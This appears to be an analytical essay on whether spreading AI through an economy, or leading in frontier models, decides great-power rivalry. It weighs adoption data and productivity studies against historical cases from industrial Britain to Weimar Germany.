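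Kang thinks China is different. It has four times America's population, so it can match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, who measures power by multiplying a country's total output by its output per person. By that measure, China would score a quarter as high as America if it matched America's total output. To draw level, it would need half of America's output per person, which would give it twice America's total output.

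Ding adds that Japan came much closer to the American level than China has. Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent, while China's total output is now about 65 percent. But the two Japanese figures cannot have been calculated the same way, because with half the population and 85 percent of the output per person, Japan would have had about 42 percent of America's total output. The 71 percent figure probably reflects exchange rates when the yen was very strong.

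Exchange rates also make China look smaller, because many things cost less there. Adjusted for prices, China's economy is about 30 percent larger than America's, and its output per person is a little under a third of the American level. Its score on Beckley's measure is then about 0.4, against 0.36 for Japan at its peak (0.42 × 0.85). By that calculation China has already matched Japan's peak, and its larger population gives it more room to grow.

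### Evidence beyond the three cases

Ding also ran a statistical test for the book, using data he collected on 19 advanced and emerging economies from 1995 to 2020. Countries with broader training in software engineering made more use of computers. The test includes countries that were never candidates for world leadership, which helps to show that the link between skills and adoption is not limited to the great powers.

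It still tests only one part of the theory, the link between skills and the spread of computers, and does not show that this spread changed the ranking of nations. Rich countries can afford both more universities and more computers, and heavy computer use can itself create demand for programming courses. Statistical controls can reduce these problems, but 19 countries over 25 years do not provide enough data to remove them.

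In *Research*, an annotated list of his publications, Ding describes a 2023 paper that compares the Soviet Union in the early postwar period with the United States before the First World War. He argues that a country's ability to spread innovations is a better guide to its long-term growth than its ability to produce them. Observers in the late 1950s, impressed by Soviet satellites, could easily have overestimated the Soviet economy. Soviet engineers, for example, helped to pioneer continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, but by the late 1980s the Soviet Union made less than a fifth of its steel this way, while Japan made more than nine-tenths.

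### How long the gains took

Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but electricity did not have a large effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half in the early 1920s. The growth rate of manufacturing productivity was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked roughly half of this acceleration to electric motors.

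Factories took so long to benefit from electricity mainly because they had to be rebuilt. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. Later they used several motors, each driving a group of machines. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many owners also had working steam equipment and no reason to scrap it early.

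Steam took even longer. Crafts calculated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that before 1830 steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labor productivity. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned so much coal that steam was too expensive for most uses until the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Crafts found that computers had a much larger effect than steam, and sooner.

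Britain had pulled ahead of the Netherlands and France by about 1840, before steam contributed much. The United States had passed Britain by 1913, before electricity transformed its factories. Steam and electricity therefore mainly extended leads that already existed, which is why Ding gives more credit to iron machinery and machine tools.

The productivity gains from computers also came after a delay. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The American productivity boom began around 1995, more than 40 years after the first commercial computers but only 24 years after the first microprocessor.

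The starting date for AI is uncertain too. Ding counts from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat older methods in an image-recognition contest. Forty years from then would be 2052. He told ECIPE in 2025 that he did not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030. But he also acknowledged that the count could start with the statistical methods of the 1960s, in which case much of the waiting might already be over.

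Countries have come to adopt new technologies sooner after their invention. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This lag fell from more than a century for steamships to less than two decades for personal computers. Differences in adoption dates accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

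However, a technology can reach a country without being widely used there. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively they used it. Ding cites a 2015 study by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal that found a similar pattern within countries. New methods were reaching the leading firms of different countries faster than before, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies was widening. A Chinese laboratory can match an American model within months, but that does not mean that hospitals and builders in either country will soon use such models well.

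### What the history cannot settle

Ding studied three industrial revolutions, almost all there have been, and he knew how each had turned out, so it is hard to tell whether his theory would have picked the winner in advance. Drezner and colleagues raise this problem. Drezner accepts that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but objects that nobody can use the theory to plan ahead without knowing which new technology is a general-purpose one. The choice of technology matters in the historical cases too, since Ding's explanation of Britain works if the general-purpose technology is iron machinery but fails if it is steam.

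Ding replies that researchers can identify general-purpose technologies early, though not perfectly. One method is to study patent citations. Patents that cite machine-learning inventions come from a wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology inventions, which suggests that AI will have broader uses. He grants that forecasters should be humble, since 20 years earlier many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy.

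Wei and Solingen want to know in advance which institutions will spread a technology well. Ding answers that the form of these institutions has changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, while their purpose has stayed the same. This is reasonable as history, but it gives a government little guidance on whether to expand universities or apprenticeships. Ding suspects that decentralized education adapts better, but leaves the question for further research.

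Drezner also complains that Ding leaves out politics. Spreading a technology creates losers, who may try to block it, and the benefits may arrive decades after the politicians who funded them have left office. Ding answers that governments can at least avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of American AI engineers. He admits that the political fights over training deserve more study. He says less about workers who lose their jobs to the technology, even though the social harm from industrialization was severe enough to threaten governments.

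The largest gap in the evidence is that no winner in Ding's cases was far behind in the technology it spread. Britain and the United States each invented or improved a good part of what they used. The United States borrowed German chemistry, but it had its own pioneers in electricity and machine tools. The cases show that leading a few industries is not enough, but they leave open whether a country could lag well behind the frontier and still come out ahead by training more engineers.

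The history fits a sprint followed by a marathon at least as well as it fits Ding's marathon alone. A country first has to get close enough to the frontier to have technology worth spreading, and after that the slow work of adoption mostly determines its rank. A country several months behind the frontier is probably close enough, as long as the gap doesn't grow.

### Whether AI agents could shorten the marathon

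In Ding's theory, a shortage of skilled people is the main bottleneck, but AI may supply the skills itself. Factory owners needed people to work out how to rearrange the machines for electric motors, whereas an AI agent can study a firm's records, propose a new way of working, write the software and train the staff. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might therefore differ from every earlier general-purpose technology by driving its own spread through its ability to replicate. Change has already been fast in software, where an agent can do much of the work without touching anything physical, as Anthropic's reliance on Claude for most of its code suggests.

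In an interview with The New Bazaar, Ding discussed a related argument that AI systems may soon improve one another so quickly that the old delays disappear. He expected commercial use of AI to be messier, because people would still have to monitor the systems and reorganize their work around them. He conceded that agents could change which skills matter. Using an agent may depend on explaining clearly what one wants, which an engineering degree does not necessarily teach.

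This concession could weaken Ding's conclusion about the present rivalry. He thinks the United States is well placed partly because, by his count, 159 of its universities can train AI engineers to a basic standard, compared with 29 in China. If AI agents do much of that engineering, the American advantage in universities shrinks, and access to good models and the chips to run them becomes more important. That would favor the United States for a different reason and make the diffusion account more like the frontier account.

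Other delays have little to do with engineering skill. Fredrik Erixon, who interviewed Ding for ECIPE, pointed out that adopting a technology can mean destroying what people have already invested in. A modern hospital depends on specialists who spent years learning to work in a particular way, so reorganizing it may be harder than reorganizing a factory was in 1920. Even if an AI agent could quickly design the new hospital, doctors, insurers and regulators would still have to agree to it.

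The faster AI agents make adoption, the more a lead in AI models matters. Suppose one country takes a quarter less time than its rival to get AI into wide use. If the rival needs 40 years, as American factories did with electricity, the faster country gains ten years, and a seven-month lead in models hardly matters. If the rival needs four years, the faster country still gains a year. At 28 months, faster adoption gains seven months, the same as the lead in models. If agents made adoption any quicker than that, the country with the better models would be ahead.

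## Which countries are putting AI to use

Faster adoption can make up for weaker models only if the country with the best models is slow to use them. By the most widely quoted measure, the United States is slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranked it 24th in the world for the second half of 2025, with 28.3 percent of working-age people using generative AI. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64 percent and Singapore second with 61 percent, though neither builds frontier models.

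The ranking comes from Microsoft (2026), which concluded that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad use. By the second quarter of 2026, the American share had risen to 33.0 percent, enough for 21st place, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Ireland had reached third place with 49.9 percent, according to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. The United States gained 1.7 percentage points that quarter, and at that pace it would need about two and a half years to reach Ireland's current level. That is several times the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones.

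### What counts as a user

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as a programmer whose agents run all day. Microsoft estimates the share of that age group using AI from anonymized data on more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and adjusts for other devices, internet access and population.

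Stanford's report also includes a survey in which about 53 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, a very different figure from Microsoft's. People can report any use they remember, on any device, while Microsoft has to infer most use from computers that run its own software. The same questions would probably produce higher numbers in other countries too, so the survey figure does not mean that the United States really ranks third.

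Microsoft's measure of AI use is least reliable for China. It put Chinese use at 15.4 percent in the first half of 2025, against 26.3 percent for the United States. But the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. The Finnish trade article *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* (ETN) reports that Microsoft will count more AI services in its next edition, which should raise China's share especially. Until then, the ranking is poor evidence that Americans use AI more than the Chinese do.

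The United States ranks higher in usage data from a single AI company, Anthropic, which divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. The United States came fifth on this index in February 2026, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The index measures how much a country uses Claude rather than how many people have tried AI, and it favors places with many programmers. It also can't be used to compare the United States with China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

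Rich countries tend to use AI more on either measure. Anthropic found that 1 percent more income per person went with 0.7 percent more Claude use. On Microsoft's measure, the United States uses AI less than its income would predict. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* attributes this partly to low use in rural counties, but that explains little of the gap. In the first quarter of 2026, use averaged 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 31.3 percent nationwide. If the whole country had used AI as much as its metropolitan counties, it would have ranked 19th instead of 21st.

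Government policy may explain more. The UAE wants AI agents to handle half of its federal services within two years and plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use them, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). Its government schools teach AI from kindergarten. Stanford HAI also links the low American ranking to a more cautious public.

### What firms report

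Business surveys come closer to measuring what matters for growth. The main official ones are the American survey described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and the yearly survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Stanford HAI also reprints an international survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

| Survey | What counts as use | Result |
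|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17 to 20% of American firms |
| Eurostat, 2025 | A firm with at least ten employees used at least one of several AI technologies | 20% of EU firms; 42% in Denmark, 38% in Finland |
| McKinsey, 2025 | The respondent said their organization used AI in at least one function | 90% in North America, 91% in Europe, 88% in Greater China |

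American firms are likely to be somewhat ahead of European firms, although the first two results are similar, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and asks about a longer period, both of which probably raise its figure. Denmark and Finland, at the top of Eurostat's list, ranked 22nd and 30th among countries on Microsoft's measure in mid-2026. Their firms may have been quicker to use AI than their populations, or Eurostat's and Microsoft's figures may measure different things.

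McKinsey's figures are much higher because its respondents tend to work for larger organizations, and because a multinational counts as a user even if only its marketing department has a chatbot. Larger firms also use AI more in the official American data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Some workers also use AI before their employers adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

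American firms are adopting AI steadily. Just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. Comparisons with figures from before November 2025 are risky, because the Census Bureau changed its survey question that month. It had previously asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, which left out firms that used AI just for tasks such as accounting (Federal Reserve, 2026).

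None of these surveys measures whether firms have reorganized their work, which produced the large gains from electricity. McKinsey's question about AI agents comes closest. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10 percent of organizations used agents at scale in 2025. Even in the functions where agents were most common, about two-thirds or more of organizations did not use them at all.

### China's AI Plus plan

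In August 2025, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan called *AI Plus* to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

The plan does not define penetration, which could mean the share of people who own a device with an AI assistant, the share of new devices that come with one, or the share of firms that use an agent. Most Chinese adults already have a smartphone, so software updates could give many of them an assistant. A factory that gives one clerk a chatbot might count the same as one that redesigns its production line. Local officials reporting progress to Beijing would have good reason to choose the easiest definition, so China could announce success in 2027 without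 much change in how its firms work. The plan may still matter a great deal, since it shows local governments and state-owned companies that Beijing expects them to use AI.

Cheap open-weight models make the plan easier to carry out. A Chinese hospital can run one on its own servers, without sending patients' records to another company or paying for each query. In a 2025 article in the medical journal JAMA, Zeng and colleagues reported that at least 300 Chinese hospitals had started using DeepSeek's models within months of R1's release, and asked whether this was too fast. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that DeepSeek is also gaining ground in Africa, where subscriptions to American services are expensive for most people.

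China also installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, about 290,000 of 542,000, according to Stanford HAI. The United States installed about 34,000, but China has roughly eight times as many manufacturing workers, so the two countries installed a similar number per worker. The statistics include any reprogrammable machine arm that moves along three or more axes, and many of these repeat a fixed movement without AI. The figures therefore don't show that AI is already running Chinese factories, but they do show that Chinese manufacturers are willing to invest in automation, which could give AI more to control later.

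Ding doubts that China will do well at diffusion. He has argued since 2023 that foreign observers overrate the country because they look at its best laboratories and largest companies, and that it has a "diffusion deficit," meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Mobile payments spread quickly among Chinese consumers, but ordinary businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software.

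In McKinsey's survey, reported AI use in Greater China rose by 13 percentage points in a year and has almost caught up with North America. This seems to contradict Ding, but the survey mostly covers the kind of organization he already expects to do well. Testing his claim would require a representative survey of small Chinese firms with a question like the Census Bureau's, and the Chinese government has not published a comparable one. The AI Plus plan partly fits his diagnosis, because a government satisfied with how technology spreads through its economy would have less need of such a plan. But the plan may also prove him wrong if cheap models and official pressure can make up for the shortage of trained AI engineers he sees in China.

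### What AI has done for productivity

The best evidence on productivity comes from individual workplaces. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Those with the assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced resolved 30 to 35 percent more. Cui and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third company. The companies gave a randomly chosen group access to a coding assistant, and those programmers completed 26 percent more tasks.

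Experts may gain less from AI on difficult tasks. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR had trouble repeating the experiment later because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, but it thought AI had probably begun to speed them up by late 2025.

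Results for whole firms are smaller and less consistent. Stanford HAI summarizes a study by Aldasoro and colleagues of 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024, which found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent. Firms that choose AI may be better managed to begin with, so the study used adoption by similar American firms to estimate the effect. The gains were larger in firms that spent more on training, which supports Ding's emphasis on skills. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who reported widespread use but very little effect on productivity so far. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains, but the 4 percent estimate depends on the American firms being a fair comparison.

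The evidence is weaker still for whole countries. American productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, according to Brynjolfsson, who suggests that firms may be starting to recover the costs of reorganizing around AI. But a single good year can have many other causes. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI was adding only 0.01 percentage points a year to the part of growth that does not come from more workers or capital.

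The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development projects that AI will raise annual growth in output per worker over a decade by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and Britain, and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have smaller finance and information technology sectors. The difference would leave Italy and Japan about 2 to 5 percent behind after ten years. This gap is modest, about what a six-month lag would produce if economies were growing by 4 to 10 percent a year. These studies provide little evidence about China, and none of them shows that the UAE or Singapore has gained more than the United States from using AI more widely.

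### Whether the newest models are necessary

An old model can be enough for routine work. The support agents in Brynjolfsson's study used an assistant built on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which any recent open-weight model easily outperforms, so a country years behind the frontier could have had those gains. A small specialized model may even do better than a large general one. Microsoft's Judson Althoff said a model trained on Alaska Airlines' repair records gave better results than frontier models at a lower cost, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*. This is weak evidence, because Althoff runs the business that sells such models.

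Other gains depended on better models. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored about 50 percent in Japanese and 70 percent in English, while GPT-4o scored 80 percent in Japanese and 89 percent in English. Microsoft thinks such improvements help explain why AI use in Japan grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. It also reports that use in South Korea rose after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. New government policies may explain part of the growth in both countries.

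Programming changed even faster. Developers uploaded 78 percent more code changes to the website GitHub in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Microsoft attributes much of the increase to coding agents released since late 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more useful software, but older models could not have done this work. In each of these cases, a follower country would have had to wait several months for a good enough model.

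It would be more useful to know how much a worker loses by using a model that is seven months old. The workplace experiments don't measure this because they compare people who have AI with people who do not. A large firm could find out by randomly giving its employees either the older or the newer model.

Wider use of AI can compensate for weaker models. In mid-2026, about 50 percent of working-age people in Ireland used AI, compared with 33 percent in the United States. If people in both countries used it equally often and for similar work, Ireland would gain as much per working-age person as the United States even if its models were only two-thirds as useful. Last year's model is probably well over two-thirds as useful as the newest one for answering customers' questions, but it may not be for writing software with agents.

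## How earlier technological upheavals strengthened or weakened states

Wider use of AI can make up for weaker models, but it also brings the disruption sooner. A country that automated most of its offices in three years would have to find new work for its clerks just as fast. Supporters of the adaptation account think a country's power depends largely on how it handles this task. Their evidence is mostly historical, because AI has not yet changed any society as much as the Industrial Revolution changed Britain.

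### Polanyi's argument

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi published *The Great Transformation* in 1944 to explain why a prosperous Europe had collapsed into depression, fascism and war. He blamed the nineteenth-century attempt to let markets regulate themselves. He argued that earlier markets were "embedded" in society because custom, religion and government limited what people could buy and sell. A self-regulating market leaves people dependent on whatever wages and prices it produces. It treats labor, land and money as ordinary goods, although nobody produces them for sale. Labor differs from a good like cloth because merchants can store unsold cloth until demand recovers, while unemployed weavers still need money for food.

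People hurt by markets seek protection. Polanyi used the term "double movement" for the expansion of markets and the counter-movement to restrain them. The counter-movement produced factory laws and trade unions in Victorian Britain, and he thought it also helped bring fascism to power between the world wars. The theory is hard to disprove because such different outcomes all fit it. The narrower claim that early protection leads to moderate politics and a lack of protection leads to extremism is easier to test.

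Jeremy Shapiro, research director at the European Council on Foreign Relations, applied this argument to AI in The Ideas Letter. He expects AI to displace workers, who will lose income and status and react politically, often by electing leaders who promise to tear up the existing order. Their government would become weaker or more erratic, and the country would lose power however good its technology is. Countries that protect their people, he argues, can tolerate faster change, pursue an industrial policy for decades and keep public support for a costly foreign policy.

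If each of the four steps in this chain followed from the one before 70 percent of the time, the whole chain would run to the end only 24 percent of the time. Shapiro also extends Polanyi's argument from markets to a technology. This matters because a government would need different remedies for wages lost to a machine than for the same wages lost to a banking crisis.

### Wages and riots in industrial Britain

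Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of workers waiting a long time to benefit from machines. *Engels’ pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009), compares output per worker with wages after inflation. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

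In Allen's explanation, new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Factory owners saved and invested much of this money, and by the middle of the century they had built enough machinery for wages to grow along with output. This explanation is nearly the opposite of Shapiro's argument, because it implies that inequality helped pay for Britain's growth and that taxing profits heavily to protect workers might have slowed the country's rise.

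Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the gap between growth in output per worker and in wages. He estimates that output per worker rose by 39 percent, while wages rose by 18 percent on Allen's own price index and by 35 and 46.5 percent on two other sets of estimates. He also finds that labor's share of national income barely changed. The price of British cloth fell much faster than the prices of the goods workers bought, so wages kept up with the value of what workers produced but didn't buy them much more. Population growth also held wages down. Crafts estimates that the same growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. He concludes that the period is a poor template for fears about AI.

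Workers in some trades fared much worse than the average. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. In 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing the frames that let employers use untrained workers to make cheaper goods. Their movement, Luddism, spread to skilled cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. The government sent about 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had first taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal, and Parliament made breaking a frame punishable by death. Britain kept fighting Napoleon throughout the unrest and helped defeat him in 1815.

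The best statistical evidence that machines caused unrest comes from farming. Farm laborers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 laborers in Kent, England, began to destroy the machines, and more than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines. They found that 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine had a riot, compared with 13.6 percent of parishes without one.

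That difference does not prove that the machines caused the riots, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where laborers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate the machines' effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Farmers in parishes with lighter soil bought more machines for reasons unrelated to how angry their laborers were, and before 1830 those parishes had been no more prone to riot. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

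The true effect per machine was probably much smaller, because newspapers and surveys missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. If the records captured about one machine in nine in every parish, each machine led to about 0.7 riots, which would still be a large effect.

Machines alone were also not enough to cause a revolt. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry. In 1830 the harvest was poor, news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and many laborers had lost the common land where they used to keep a cow. Near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work, the effect of machines on riots was only a third as large as it was farther away.

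The British government used soldiers to put down the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were hanged, and sent hundreds more to Australia. Two years later Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, a moderate reform that gave more people the vote. Some economists argue that it did so partly because the riots had frightened its members. Britain did not become weaker as a result of the disruption.

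There is one hint that unrest weakened Britain technologically. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the use of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in areas where people had rioted. The 2020 article does not include this finding among its conclusions. Even if the finding is right, the slowdown was local, and Britain remained the leading industrial country for decades.

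### Rulers who blocked machines

A government that fears unrest can also try to block new machines. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued that European rulers did this for centuries because they gained little from the machines and could be overthrown by a mob. Queen Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because it would turn her subjects into beggars. Several European cities banned a loom that wove many ribbons at once.

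Frey thinks Britain industrialized first partly because its government began to side with manufacturers against workers who opposed machines. Merchants and manufacturers had gained influence in Parliament, and Britain depended on trade to compete with other states. In 1769 Parliament made destroying a mill punishable by death. In 1779, after crowds had wrecked cotton machinery in Lancashire, magistrates at Preston resolved that destroying machines in Britain would only drive them to other countries. American officials make much the same argument about AI and China today.

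Emperor Francis I of Austria kept his capital quiet by resisting industrialization, but this somewhat weakened the empire in the long run. He banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 because he feared the poor workers who would gather there, and he later opposed steam railways. Austria stayed calm for much of his reign, though revolution reached Vienna in 1848. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks, bringing up its troops on five railway lines while Austria had one. Prussia also had better rifles and staff officers, so slow industrialization was only part of the reason for Austria's defeat.

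In 1789 crowds in Normandy destroyed hundreds of spinning machines. The historian Jeff Horn argued that French governments and manufacturers mechanized more cautiously afterward because they knew workers could help overthrow a state. If Horn is right, unrest can weaken a country even when the machine breakers never take power, because it makes governments and manufacturers more cautious about adopting new technology.

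### Why German democracy collapsed

Germany in the early 1930s offers the strongest support for Polanyi and Shapiro's argument. Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed rate. A government that kept this promise in a slump could not easily devalue its currency or spend more, so it had to let wages and prices fall. Shapiro argues that German democracy lost its authority because the government chose to protect the country's credit at the expense of its people.

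The number of unemployed Germans rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, nevertheless cut public spending and raised taxes, mostly by emergency decree. He hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to cancel the payments Germany owed for the First World War. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932.

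In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) tested whether Brüning's spending cuts contributed to the Nazis' rise. They studied four elections between 1930 and 1933 in about 100 cities and 1,000 rural and urban districts. Because Brüning's government decided most of the cuts nationally, a city's losses depended largely on how much it had relied on national money beforehand. The Nazi vote grew more in cities that lost more spending, after allowing for unemployment and local economic conditions. Neighboring districts on opposite sides of a state border showed a similar pattern.

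The effect was substantial. According to VoxEU's *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*, the Nazis' vote share was two to five percentage points higher where cuts were one standard deviation deeper, a typical difference between cities. For comparison, the party gained 19 points nationally between September 1930 and July 1932. The method shows that harder-hit places moved further toward the Nazis, but not how many Germans would have voted for them if there had been no cuts anywhere.

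Unemployment alone explains the result less well. Germans who had lost their jobs were more likely to vote Communist, while the Nazis did better among slightly better-off people who still had something to lose from tax rises and spending cuts. The United States also had very high unemployment, but its voters did not turn to extremists on a comparable scale. In the second half of 1932 a new chancellor eased the cuts, the economy began to recover, and the Nazi vote fell to 33.1 percent, which left the party the largest but without a majority. President Hindenburg still made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, because conservative politicians thought they could control him.

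Technology played a small part in Germany's crisis of the early 1930s. German companies mechanized their mines and factories in the 1920s, and people at the time blamed machines for some of the lost jobs. But unemployment quadrupled because investment collapsed, foreigners stopped lending and banks failed. Economic policy then made the losses worse. Historians still dispute how much choice Chancellor Brüning had, because nobody abroad would lend to the German government after 1930. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931 and recovered sooner, and its fascists never won a seat in Parliament.

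The German case is therefore evidence that people who suddenly lose income and security can turn against democracy, whatever caused the loss, and that a government can make this more likely. It provides little evidence on whether machines bring down governments.

Hitler's Germany also did not weaken at once. It rearmed and dominated the continent by the summer of 1940, but by 1945 it had lost the war and its independence. The new regime also threw away its scientific lead by dismissing about one in seven of the physicists at its universities in 1933 and 1934, mostly because they were Jewish. Some of the scientists who fled later helped the United States build the atomic bomb. If disruption makes a country lose power, the reason may be reckless decisions by the leaders it brings in, and the damage may take a decade to appear.

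### Why Britain and the United States rose anyway

The most serious objection to the view that adaptation matters more is that Britain and the United States led the industrial world even though both industrialized harshly. In the 1830s and 1840s, life expectancy in Britain's largest industrial towns was around 30 years, against about 40 in the country as a whole. The United States had no national unemployment insurance until 1935. Around 100 people died in the American railroad strike of 1877, and governments repeatedly sent troops against strikers. In 1892 a new People's Party, angry at railroads and banks, won 8.5 percent of the presidential vote. The United States still overtook Britain in output per person.

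If disruption alone made countries lose power, neither Britain nor the United States should have become the leading power. A defender of Polanyi has to explain why they avoided Germany's fate.

| | Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Germany, 1928 to 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the losses | Average wages grew slowly for decades, while particular trades collapsed | Unemployment quadrupled in four years |
| Total output | Growing | Falling, by 8 percent between 1931 and 1932 alone |
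| Other options for workers | Jobs in factory towns, and later emigration | Few jobs anywhere, and few countries accepting migrants |
| Political voice | Almost no workers could vote | All adults could vote |
| Government response | Soldiers, poor relief and slow reform | Spending cuts and higher taxes |

The size and speed of the shock probably mattered most. A hand-loom weaver's son could see that the trade was declining and take a factory job instead, whereas a German clerk could lose a job, some savings and part of an unemployment benefit within two years. Economic growth also helped. Allen notes that British wages, though stagnant, were among the highest in the world, and millions of Europeans emigrated to America for the wages there.

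Emigration relieved the pressure less than people sometimes assume. More than 10 million people left the British Isles between 1815 and 1914, but most of them went after 1840, when the worst unrest was over. A nearby factory town mattered more than emigration to farm laborers in 1830, as the riots that year show.

Repression worked in Britain partly because the people in charge were united and the rioters were scattered. Repression would have been harder in Germany in 1932. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, while the Nazis' private army had about 400,000 members, and many conservatives wanted to end the republic.

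The most uncomfortable difference for modern democracies is that people who lose their jobs to AI will be able to vote immediately, as Germans could in 1932. The ruined weavers who broke frames in 1812 could not vote, and Parliament extended the vote to most working men only in 1867 and 1884, after wages had begun to rise. But a wide vote does not have to lead to disaster. Most white American men could vote throughout the country's industrialization, and in the 1930s American voters chose Franklin Roosevelt, who responded to the Depression with public works and social insurance.

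Britain also did more for its poor than the objection suggests. Its parishes had to support them, and the economic historian Peter Lindert estimates that England spent a larger share of its income on poor relief around 1820 than its neighbors did. Many parishes topped up low wages, which according to Allen kept men in the countryside. Polanyi thought these payments harmed workers by holding wages down, but also that Britain had no true labor market until Parliament restricted the payments in 1834. Parliament limited children's working hours in textile factories in 1833 and women's in 1844. The counter-movement began early in Britain and won enough to keep most workers away from revolution.

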